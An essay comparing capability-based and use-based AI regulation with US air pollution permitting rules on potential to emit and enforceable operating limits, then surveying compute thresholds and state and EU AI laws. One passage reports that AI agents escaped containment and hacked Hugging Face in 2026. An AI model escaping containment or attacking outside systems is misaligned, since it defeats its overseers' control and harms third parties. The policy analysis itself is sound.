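# Regulating AI by What a System Could Do or by What It Is Used For: A Comparison with Air Pollution Permits

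## Two ways to decide what gets regulated

Regulators rarely have the staff to supervise everything equally, so most systems of regulation include a test for who faces the strict rules. The test can be based on the worst a thing could do or on what people actually do with it. Air pollution agencies in the United States have worked with this choice for about fifty years. They judge a plant by the most it could emit in a year, unless its owner accepts enforceable limits on how it runs. Governments writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same choice between basing a rule on what an AI model can do and basing it on what the model is used for.

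The same problem arises in air permitting with the diesel generators that data centers keep for power cuts. Each one could physically run all 8,760 hours of the year, but in practice even twenty hours would be high. In *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality*, the permitting consultant Barnes (2025) put testing at about ten hours a year per generator. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in 2024 that most data center operators had seen no more than two outages per site in two years, nearly all of them between one and five hours long.

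To decide which rules apply to an emergency generator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumes by default that it runs 500 hours a year. This figure falls between running around the clock and actual use, which may be less than a day. The default dates from a 1995 memorandum, and EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* still gave it in October 2026. Alaska DEC's *Calculating Potential to Emit (PTE) for Emergency Generator* explains the memorandum's reasoning. Owners can't control when the grid fails, and power cuts rarely last more than a day, so a realistic worst case is far less than a full year of operation. The guidance doesn't cover generators that also run while the utility can supply power.

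An AI model that a company sells to summarize invoices may also write software well enough to help someone break into a computer network. This is common because developers build one general model and sell it for many purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, lists financial analysis and document creation alongside strong abilities in software engineering. A regulator who looks at use would treat the invoice model as a bookkeeping tool, while one who looks at capability would consider that it might help an attacker. The worst case has no limit like the length of a power cut, because users decide what to ask for next.

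Both approaches have drawbacks. Data centers in Virginia emitted only 7 percent of what their permits allowed in 2023, by JLARC's count, so a regulator who plans for the maximum is planning for something that rarely happens. But a regulator who plans for actual emissions may be unprepared if they rise quickly. VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* describes Virginia Commonwealth University research that found the region's data centers could emit 10 to 20 times more than they do now and stay within their permits. The researchers pointed to a winter storm in January 2026, when the federal Department of Energy allowed a grid operator to ask data centers to run their generators. Someone can change the invoice model's use even faster, by writing one new line of text.

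### The terms

A trigger is the fact about a plant, model, use or company that makes a set of rules apply. If that fact is a quantity, the threshold is the value at which the rules start to apply, such as 100 tons of a pollutant a year. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the amount of computation behind a model and its number of users as examples for AI. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

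Capability means what a model can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Its counterpart in air law is potential to emit, roughly the most pollution a plant could release in a year given its design and any enforceable limits. Use means the task or setting in which someone deploys an AI system. It corresponds to actual emissions, the amount a plant releases.

An operating limit is a binding restriction on how someone may run a plant or an AI system, not on what the plant or system can do. According to Barnes, data centers commonly accept a yearly cap on tons of emissions, hours of running or gallons of fuel. The cap doesn't change how powerful their engines are. AI developers have safeguards, which restrict what users can get from a model without removing the underlying ability. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking and a rule that only vetted customers get access.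 A safeguard isn't binding, and so isn't yet an operating limit, if the company may switch it off whenever it likes.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Many AI rules are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce a model, rather than directly on capability or use. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. It is a total, like the gallons a generator burns in a year, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of the chips for a week to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. An American executive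 order of 2023, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10^26.

Regulators count training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, because they can know it early, not because the arithmetic itself is dangerous. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas tests of ability can't be run until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check it, since a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing how the model works.

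Compute is only loosely linked to danger, though. Heim and Koessler describe three correlations: more compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data; lower loss tends to come with greater capability; and greater capability tends to come with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and using capability tests to decide what the developer must then do. They cite a precedent in EPA's ecological risk assessments, where officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a fuller study. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes thresholds for compute, capability and risk, and gives each a separate function.

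The relationship between training computation and ability also changes over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, the computation needed for a given ability would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about two years on the lowest estimate and about seven months on the highest. A fixed threshold then misses models it was meant to catch. It can also catch too many, because developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers training compute a useful proxy for capability but warns that regulators must either raise a threshold over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models. Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses while working on a user's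 request. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to that computation.

Developers have the same trouble finding a measure to govern themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss is more closely tied to capability than compute is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of the rival developer Anthropic but noted that the measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Much of what a regulator would worry about in the invoice model comes from that second stage.

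### How far the comparison holds

Each main element of air permitting has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Air permitting | AI | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Potential emissions | Capability | The most the thing could do |
| Actual emissions | Use | What happens in practice |
| Permit limit | Safeguard or access restriction | A restriction that leaves the underlying power in place |
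| Stack test, which measures exhaust while a plant runs | Capability evaluation, which sets a model tasks and scores the results | A measurement under test conditions |

The comparison is weak in three places. One is that emissions can be added up in tons, while no one can add skill at hacking to knowledge of biology. JLARC could calculate that if every data center in Northern Virginia reached its permitted maximum, they would release over 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources in the region typically emit in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to a common measure for AI, with a statistical method that places models on a single numerical scale even when they were given different tests. A regulator could use such a scale to rank models but not to calculate the combined capability of two of them, and one overall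 score does not show whether a model is better at bookkeeping or at breaking into networks.

Combining models may even create more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with two models: a highly autonomous one that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker one that has some. Working together, the two could create a serious risk that neither creates alone. Air law has a mild form of the unit problem, since a ton of carbon monoxide is not equivalent to a ton of nitrogen oxides. Regulators therefore set a separate threshold for each pollutant. In Virginia, a new development needs a permit if it could emit over 40 tons of nitrogen oxides or over 100 tons of carbon monoxide a year. AI rules could likewise set separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, but each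 would need its own measure.

The maximum is also harder to find for a model than for a plant. For a generator, the manufacturer supplies emission rates that the engine should not exceed, and the applicant multiplies them by hours of operation. Choosing the hours can take some judgment, as the 500-hour default shows, but the engine itself is predictable. Developers and outside testers have to learn what a model can do by giving it tasks, and those tasks may be too easy to find its limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organization that tests how well models handle long tasks, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. That result is a lower bound, so a regulator can't use it to establish the worst case.

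An AI system's maximum capability can also change. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on them, and that its abilities are hardest to establish during training, when some may not yet be determinate. An owner can modify a generator, but finding a better way to draw power from it does not increase its capacity.

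The comparison is also weak because an AI model, unlike a plant, doesn't stay in one place. Virginia issues its data center permits site by site, so an inspector knows where to find the generators, and a second generator costs about as much as the first. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who has the file can copy it. If the developer publishes the parameters, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable computers can run and alter, including its safeguards. Someone who steals the file can do the same. A restriction on one company's AI service doesn't affect copies held elsewhere. This is probably the most serious of the three weaknesses, because air permits rely on limits that stay attached to a particular piece of equipment, such as a cap on a generator's hours.

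### Four positions

The debate over AI rules has four main positions, and three of them correspond to something in the air system's treatment of a plant:

- Capability: strict duties should begin when a model becomes able to do serious harm, whatever its maker sells it for, with training compute often standing in for that ability.
- Use: duties should depend on the task or setting, such as hiring or lending, whatever model is behind the system.
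- Capability lowered by enforceable limits: a developer should be able to move a powerful model into a lighter class by accepting operating limits that an outsider can check, as the owner of a plant can.
- The developer as a company: rules should cover the large firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest annual spending of more than $1 billion on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

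All four approaches can sound reasonable in the abstract, and a legislature could combine them. They differ more in practice, in how easily a company can stay on the lenient side of the line without making anything safer, how an inspector would find out whether a company is keeping to an operating limit, and when each approach lets serious harm through or puts heavy duties on people who pose little danger.

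## How air permits count potential emissions and enforceable limits

A large plant in the United States usually needs one air permit before construction starts, under a program called new source review, and another to operate. In both cases the strictest requirements apply to major sources, and a plant can be a major source because of what it could emit, even if it never emits that much. Most of the arguments about how to count potential emissions came out of "prevention of significant deterioration", the branch of new source review for places where the air already meets national standards. Congress added this branch to the Clean Air Act in 1977 to keep the air in those places from getting worse.

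### The definition, clause by clause

eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal rule for clean-air areas, begins its definition of potential to emit with "the maximum capacity of a stationary source to emit a pollutant". A stationary source is everything on a site that emits, as long as it belongs to one industrial group, stands on adjoining land and is under the same control. Someone with forty generators on one campus therefore has to count them as one source.

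A plant's potential emissions are the most it could emit "under its physical and operational design". If nothing restricts how the plant runs, the permit writer assumes it runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year.

The next sentence allows the owner to lower that figure. The calculation treats any physical or operational limit on the plant's capacity to emit as part of the plant's design. The examples are pollution control equipment, limits on hours of operation, and limits on the type or amount of material that the plant burns, stores or processes. They do not include a plain cap on tons of pollution, which later mattered a good deal in court.

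A limit on a plant's operation reduces its potential emissions only if the limit, or its effect on emissions, is "federally enforceable", so that EPA could take action against an owner who ignored it. For example, an owner's promise to run the plant only on weekdays does not reduce its potential emissions unless a permit turns that promise into a binding limit on hours.

The last sentence excludes secondary emissions, roughly the pollution that a plant causes elsewhere. For most industries, an agency deciding whether a plant is major also doesn't count leaks and dust that couldn't reasonably pass through a chimney or vent. The rule for operating permits, in eCFR's *Definitions*, is worded nearly the same way but requires the limit to be "enforceable by the Administrator", meaning the head of EPA.

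### The thresholds and what major status costs

A plant is a major source if either its actual or its potential emissions reach the threshold. The threshold depends on the program, the pollutant and the plant's location. In areas where ozone levels are too high, the threshold gets lower as ozone pollution gets worse.

| Program and place | Tons a year that make a plant major |
|---|---|
| New plant in a clean-air area, in a listed industry such as oil refining or cement | 100 of any regulated pollutant |
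| New plant in a clean-air area, in any other industry | 250 of any regulated pollutant |
| Operating permit, general rule | 100 of any regulated pollutant |
| Hazardous pollutants, such as benzene | 10 of one, or 25 of any combination |
| Nitrogen oxides or organic vapors, in areas with too much ozone | 100, 50, 25 or 10, depending on severity |

For a new plant, the main burden of major status is probably delay. Judge Alfred Arraj described the permit process in a 1988 opinion, which an EPA enforcement lawyer circulated within the agency (Alushin, 1988, *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation*). An applicant generally had to collect a year of air monitoring data before applying, and EPA then had up to a year to decide, so two years could pass before construction began. Arraj added in a footnote that in practice the process could take "an infinitely long time". A court could fine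 an owner who built without the permit up to $25,000 for each day of violation.

The owner also has to meet an emission limit called "best available control technology". The permitting agency sets this limit case by case, based on the greatest reduction it considers achievable after weighing energy, environmental and economic effects. The owner must also show that the new plant won't cause pollution in the surrounding air to exceed federal limits.

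Until the permit arrives, the owner may not even lay foundations or underground pipes for equipment that will emit. EPA has proposed to relax this restriction by letting owners build the parts of a plant that emit nothing while they wait, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), a summary for small businesses.

Major sources of hazardous pollutants face separate standards, which EPA bases on the best-controlled plants in each industry. An owner who keeps a plant's potential emissions below the thresholds avoids all these requirements, though the plant may still need a simpler state permit.

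### Why pollution controls count

In its 1978 regulations, EPA interpreted "potential to emit" as uncontrolled emissions, meaning what a plant would emit at full capacity without its filters and scrubbers. This interpretation made almost any sizable furnace a major source. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected it in Alabama Power v. Costle (1979, available on Justia).

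The court relied partly on the wording of the Act, which covers plants that "emit, or have the potential to emit" a given tonnage. If an agency calculates potential by ignoring all controls, potential will always exceed actual emissions, and the word "emit" adds nothing. Under the court's reading, "emit" would cover a plant whose controls had broken down or whose owner had left them off.

The court was also concerned that EPA's method would bring facilities with low actual emissions into the program. Filters of the time could remove more than 99 percent of particles from exhaust, so a plant with 100 tons of potential emissions by EPA's method might release less than one ton. The heating plant of a large high school would have counted as a major source. The court believed Congress had meant to cover large facilities that could bear the cost of review and that together caused most of the pollution.

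EPA had anticipated this problem and exempted plants that would emit less than 50 tons with their controls running. It estimated that reviewing some 2,400 applications from such plants would cost far more than the small reduction in pollution was worth. The court rejected the exemption because an agency may not set aside a statute when the costs seem to outweigh the benefits, though it may exempt trivial cases or ones it has no means of handling. EPA therefore had to correct the definition itself instead of covering too many plants and then exempting most of them.

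The court still wanted agencies to look ahead, because Congress had required review before a plant released large amounts of pollution. Agencies therefore still had to count what the plant could emit at full capacity, but now with its pollution controls working as designed.

EPA rewrote the definition in 1980 and went further than the court had required. Hunt and Seitz (1989), two of the agency's enforcement officials, explained in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* that EPA gave credit for enforceable limits on operation as well as for control equipment. An owner could now install large machines and still have the plant count as a minor source by agreeing to use them less. Such a plant is called a synthetic minor source.

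### Why a cap on emissions was not enough

The new definition left open what kind of limit an owner could rely on. In 1983 Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, began building two factories in Colorado to make waferboard, a plywood substitute made of compressed wood chips. It had no major-source permits. State permits capped each factory's yearly emissions at 78 tons of carbon monoxide and 101.5 tons of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), vapors that help form ozone (Arraj, 1987, *US v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp*). Both caps were far below the 250-ton threshold. The company argued that the caps were federally enforceable because EPA had approved Colorado's permit program, and that the factories were therefore not major sources.

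Arraj rejected the defense. The permits had come months after construction began, which was reason enough, but he added that the caps wouldn't have counted anyway. Adams (1987), in *Opinion in U.S. v. Louisiana-Pacific Corporation, D. Colo., Interpreting Certain PSD Regulations*, told EPA colleagues that under the ruling, limits on hours of operation or on the amount of material burned or produced lower a plant's potential emissions, but "blanket restrictions on actual emissions" do not.

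The reason was that an inspector can check hours and production against purchasing records, accounts, letters and the testimony of company officers, whereas a blanket cap, Arraj wrote, would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". In the company's own tests at its Wisconsin plant in 1983 and 1984, formaldehyde emissions from the presses ranged from about 9 to about 32 pounds an hour. Someone reconstructing a year's emissions from a few tests like these could reach very different totals. The equivalent in AI would be a developer's promise that its model will cause no more than a certain amount of harm, with no restriction on how anyone runs it.

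After a trial in January 1988, Arraj decided two further points. One was how badly run a plant EPA could assume when it calculated maximum emissions. The agency relied on a test at the Olathe factory in which the operators had set the wood-burning heater to take more fuel than the factory would ever need, and the fire mostly smoldered. The government argued that the result showed what the factory could emit, because someone could run the heater that way. Arraj held that potential to emit means the most a plant can release at full capacity when run as designed, and EPA lost its case over Olathe. Testers of AI models must similarly decide how far to push a model beyond its developer's intended use.

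Permits for the company's other Colorado factory, at Kremmling, restricted production to 49,950 tons of waferboard a year. A production limit would normally count, but the company had knowingly and regularly exceeded this one, so Arraj refused to count it. Otherwise a company that broke its permit would be better off than one that applied for a looser permit and became a major source when the new terms took effect. Without the limit, Kremmling could emit 265 tons of VOCs a year by EPA's method, which made it a major source.

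The penalty was only $65,000. Louisiana-Pacific had installed the most effective controls available, and nobody had shown that the factories caused a breach of air quality standards. Arraj also acknowledged that an owner needs the permit before building but can't know for certain whether a plant is major until it is running and someone has tested it. He left the risk of being wrong with the owner, who would otherwise have little reason to apply in doubtful cases.

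### What makes a limit enforceable in practice

EPA turned these rulings into instructions for permit writers in June 1989. Hunt and Seitz began from a simple formula:

potential emissions = emission rate at maximum capacity × share of capacity used × hours of operation

A permit lowers potential emissions if it restricts the plant's hours or the share of capacity it uses, or if it requires controls that reduce the emission rate. A cap on tons alone does not, because it limits the total without limiting any of these factors. Hunt and Seitz gave the example of a waferboard plant that could emit over 300 tons of carbon monoxide and had a permit limiting it to 249 tons. The plant was still a major source because the permit contained no other conditions.

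Every limit had to be enforceable "as a practical matter" as well as in law. The most detailed advice was that a limit should cover as short a period as possible, generally no more than a month, because an inspector enforcing a yearly limit may have to wait most of the year to prove a violation. In one example, a boiler's permit capped monthly fuel use, limited sulfur content and allowed at most 8,000 hours of operation a year. The permit failed because the limit on hours was yearly. It would have passed with a limit of 666 hours a month and suitable records.

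Plants whose operation varies widely and unpredictably, such as emergency boilers, could have a limit covering up to a year if it applied to a rolling total updated every month. A calendar-year limit never counted as enforceable. For a plant that closes every winter, the guidance suggested a separate limit for each month, with zero for the months it is shut.

Permits also had to require records, such as a log of operating hours that inspectors could examine. Each restriction had to be enforceable on its own. For instance, a permit that limited both the type and the amount of fuel should state the two limits separately, so that an agency could still enforce one if the other proved hard to monitor.

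Hunt and Seitz did allow emission caps in two situations, which shows that EPA objected mostly to caps that nobody could check. An agency could use a short-term cap, such as pounds per hour, where it couldn't easily specify how control equipment should run, provided that the plant measured its emissions continuously. The agency could also cap emissions from painting and coating operations that used too many products to limit one by one, if the operator calculated emissions every day from records of what it had used.

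The guidance also covered owners who accepted a limit they did not intend to keep. Suppose a company designs a 12.5-megawatt generating unit to run around the clock, then asks for a permit limiting it to 240 hours a year so that it can start building sooner. EPA would treat the permit as void from the start if it could show that the company meant to run the unit at major-source levels. Investigators could look for evidence in loan applications, shareholder reports, demand forecasts and the company's statements about its plans. They could also count it against the owner if the project made economic sense only at a higher level of operation.

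If an owner accepts a limit in good faith and later finds it unworkable, the agency can relax it. But if that change makes the plant a major source, the owner has to go through review as though construction had not yet begun, which can mean adding expensive controls to a finished plant.

### Who must be able to enforce the limit

Until 1995, EPA recognized a limit only if EPA itself could enforce it. Industry groups objected, since a state or city might hold a plant to an effective limit that EPA could not enforce. In OpenJurist's *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute argued that EPA had exceeded its authority by applying this restriction to hazardous pollutants. The D.C. Circuit agreed that EPA had not justified ignoring effective state and local controls. In September 1995,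 the D.C. Circuit (1995) followed that decision in a one-page judgment in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*. It vacated other EPA regulations containing the same restriction and sent them back to the agency.

The older rule has some merit, because a limit that only a state can enforce does little if the state doesn't enforce it. But the federal government's power to enforce a limit doesn't show that anyone is checking compliance.

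The federal definitions were never updated to match the present test. In mid-2026, the rule for clean-air areas still contained the words "federally enforceable", and the rule for operating permits still referred to the Administrator. State rules are a better guide. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Potential to Emit* accepts a limit that is federally enforceable or "legally and practicably enforceable" by a state or local agency. An owner in Illinois needs a limit that a government body can legally enforce, written so that the body can check compliance.

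EPA has revised the definition in its program for hazardous pollutants, and the revision is still in dispute. The D.C. Circuit put a challenge to it on hold in November 2025, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*.

### A worked example: forty generators

In an illustrative case, a data center has forty diesel generators, each of which emits 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full power. Together they emit 1,600 pounds, or 0.8 short tons, an hour, and their yearly total depends almost entirely on which hours the regulator counts.

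| Basis | Generator-hours a year | Tons of nitrogen oxides a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour of the year (8,760 each) | 350,400 | 7,008 |
| EPA's default for emergency generators (500 each) | 20,000 | 400 |
| Permit cap for the whole fleet | 4,750 | 95 |
| Actual running time (20 each) | 800 | 16 |

At EPA's default of 500 hours, the data center's potential emissions exceed both the 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds. With the cap, they fall below both, and the data center becomes a synthetic minor source. The cap allows an average of nearly 119 hours per generator, about six times what the fleet actually runs, so it would hardly affect the owner in an ordinary year. But the owner could not run all forty generators through an emergency lasting more than about five days.

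The same cap would be too high in a region with bad air. If the threshold for nitrogen oxides is 25 tons, the owner would have to keep the fleet below 1,250 generator-hours, or about 31 hours per generator. The fleet's actual emissions alone would make it a major source where the threshold is 10 tons.

The cap of 4,750 generator-hours applies to every 12-month period, so at the end of each month the operator adds that month's generator-hours to those of the previous eleven and compares the total with the cap. Suppose the fleet normally runs 50 generator-hours a month for testing, but then there are two long power cuts, one before New Year and one after.

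| Month | Generator-hours in the month | Calendar year so far | Last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, year 1 | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| December, year 1 | 2,900 | 3,450 | 3,450 |
| January, year 2 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 6,000 |
| December, year 2 | 50 | 3,150 | 3,150 |

Both calendar-year totals are well below 4,750 generator-hours. But in the 12 months to the end of January, the fleet ran for 6,000 generator-hours and emitted 120 tons, which is more than a minor source may emit. The rolling sum shows this at once and stays above the cap for eleven months, until the first December drops out of the total. Under a calendar-year limit, the owner could have used up two years' allowance in two months. An inspector can check the sum from the hour meters and the log alone, but also needs some assurance that the engines emit no more than 40 pounds an hour.

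Synthetic minor sources, which are plants that avoid major-source status by accepting enforceable limits, are more common than major sources. EPA's inspector general, whose office has audited samples of their permits, reported 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources for 2019, a ratio of more than two to one.

### Whether a major source can become minor later

A plant can also accept limits after it has been a major source for years. Federal policy on this has changed repeatedly for hazardous pollutants, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Under the "once in, always in" policy that EPA adopted in May 1995, a plant that was still a major source on the first compliance date for its industry's strict standards had to follow them permanently, however far its emissions later fell.

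EPA proposed replacing the policy in 2007 but never finished the rule. It withdrew the policy in January 2018 and formalized the change in a 2020 rule, which let a major source move to the lighter class at any time if it brought its emissions below the thresholds and accepted an enforceable limit on its potential emissions. In 2024 EPA restored part of the old policy. It required plants that changed class to keep following any major-source standards they had been subject to for seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Congress repealed the 2024 rule through a resolution that President Trump signed in June 2025, and EPA reinstated the 2020 text in January 2026. Lawsuits against the 2020 rule were still open in early 2026.

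The argument for "once in, always in" is that the strict standards often push emissions well below the threshold. A hypothetical plant might emit 30 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant until the standards bring it down to 2. If the plant then moves to the lighter class with a limit just under 10 tons, the owner can run the controls less often and let emissions rise almost fivefold without breaking any rule. EPA estimated that the 2020 rule would add between 919 and 1,258 tons of hazardous emissions a year nationwide.

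Supporters of reclassification reply that the Act defines a major source by what it emits or could emit, and doesn't mention the source's past. They add that an owner who can never leave the strict class has less reason to cut emissions below the threshold. This argument about incentives seems fair for plants just above the threshold, whose owners might invest in cleaner equipment to get below it. It is much weaker for a plant that is below the threshold only because of the standards its owner wants to escape.

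### Potential or actual emissions

The strongest reason to count a new plant's potential emissions is that it has no actual emissions yet. If an agency waited to measure them, the owner would already have installed the equipment and the plant would already be polluting. An owner could also run a plant below capacity at first to keep it out of the program, then increase production later. Arraj found that capacity and operating hours are easier to check than total emissions.

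Those who prefer to count actual emissions can point out that the default figure for the generators in the example above is 25 times what they release. A regulator who counts potential emissions spends staff time on plants that will never pollute much, and the owners pay for reviews and equipment that bring little benefit. The D.C. Circuit made much the same complaint about school heating plants in 1979, even though it kept potential emissions as the test. The usual answer to this objection is enforceable limits, because an owner who expects low emissions can commit to them in a permit. That works well for a data center that runs its generators twenty hours a year, but less well for a factory that can't predict its orders and may need its full capacity at short notice.

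When the owner of a major source changes existing equipment, the agency under federal law compares past actual emissions with the actual emissions the owner projects, rather than with potential emissions. Suppose an old dryer has been releasing 60 tons of VOCs a year and the owner expects 80 tons after rebuilding it. The increase of 20 tons is below the 40-ton threshold for a significant increase, so the rebuild needs no major-source review. A new dryer able to emit 150 tons a year would count as an increase of 150 tons, because it has no past emissions to compare against. If the rebuilt dryer does cause a significant increase, the project counts as a major modification regardless of the owner's projection.

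EPA adopted this use of projected emissions in a 2002 rule, over the objections of environmental groups and some governments. The D.C. Circuit upheld that part of the rule in an opinion available on FindLaw. In July 2026 the court again sided with EPA against environmental groups over the rules for deciding when a change at a major source requires new review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

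Longer operating hours alone don't normally count as a change, so an older major source can go from one shift to three without a new review unless a permit condition forbids it. A synthetic minor source must ask the agency before it runs beyond its cap.

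## The case for regulating AI by capability

Air agencies review a large plant before its owner builds it, when there are no emissions to measure. People who want to regulate AI by capability apply similar reasoning to models. A new model has no record of use, and they believe it could do serious harm before it has one.

### Why look at the model before its uses

AI models escaped human control several times in the summer of 2026. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organizations to ask for "more examination of models before they are deployed, both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). A model is deployed internally when the developer's own staff use it before customers can. Rules on hiring or lending don't apply to a model at that stage, because nobody is using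 it to hire or lend.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes one of that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had put a product on the market for this use, so a regulator working from a list of sensitive uses would have had nothing to inspect beforehand. A regulator who knew how well the models could hack would at least have had a reason to ask how OpenAI was containing them.

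Supporters also point out that a general-purpose model, like the one sold to summarize invoices, has no single use to inspect. Heim and Koessler add that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so even an ordinary fault, such as biased answers, does more damage. An agency that examines the model once can find a fault that would otherwise turn up separately in hundreds of products.

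The number of developers is also small. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Air agencies deal with thousands of major sources. AI developers who can pay for a very large training run can probably also afford safety tests.

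Duties based on capability can begin before release, which matters most for harm that no later fine could repair. Even politicians who disagree about particular bills accept this point. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill called SB 1047 in 2024, he conceded in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in a California Assembly analysis). He objected that the bill didn't rest on enough evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

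That complaint is harder to answer than the one about timing. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call it an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose starting with duties that produce evidence, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Under this approach, a regulator can ask a developer for information without first knowing that its model is dangerous.

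### Compute as a first filter

Most laws that regulate AI by capability are based on training compute, which Heim and Koessler defend only as a first filter. They reject risk estimates, capability tests and user counts for that role because the information comes too late. The first two require a model that already exists, and users can be counted only after its release.

In Heim and Koessler's scheme, crossing the compute threshold should mainly alert the regulator that the model exists and make the developer spend money on understanding its risks. Most further restrictions would wait for test results, but some precautions could begin at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think most rules on AI shouldn't depend on compute at all.

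Air permitting similarly uses a tonnage threshold to determine which plants get a full review, and the agency sets the emission limit afterwards. The American executive order of 2023 mostly followed this pattern for AI. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

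### The EU definition

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating capability directly. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on those with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model's classification therefore depends on how it compares with the best models of its time, whereas a plant becomes a major source at the same tonnage however much its neighbors emit.

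A relative definition is hard to apply, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, though the developer may try to rebut this. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The Commission can also place a model below the 10^25 threshold in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as test results and the number of businesses that use it. This makes the Act less vulnerable to a poorly chosen threshold than a law that defines the class by the number alone.

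Under a recital in the Act, an explanatory note with less force than an article, the total computation includes later steps that improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler objected to this in 2024 because research linking computation to performance covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage, and fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation as that stage. Developers also fine-tune a model many times, so a regulator would have to keep recalculating the total.

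The objection was sensible when they wrote it, but the later stages of training have since become much more important. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Counting only the computation used in pretraining would miss the computation behind gains like this.

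### Three state laws

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-model laws enacted in California (SB 53), New York (the amended RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major change by the developer. Each law reserves some duties for large developers, defined by revenue.

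The duties mostly concern openness. Developers must publish frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, disclose information about their models and report serious incidents to the state. None of the three laws requires an agency to approve a project before it goes ahead, as air permitting does. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's version as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies some power to check the companies' claims.

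The Hugging Face hack exposed a limit of this approach. Pho reports that California considered the hack below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property. A state that uses capability to decide which developers to regulate can therefore still hear little about a dangerous event until it causes harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

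### Federal bills and approval before release

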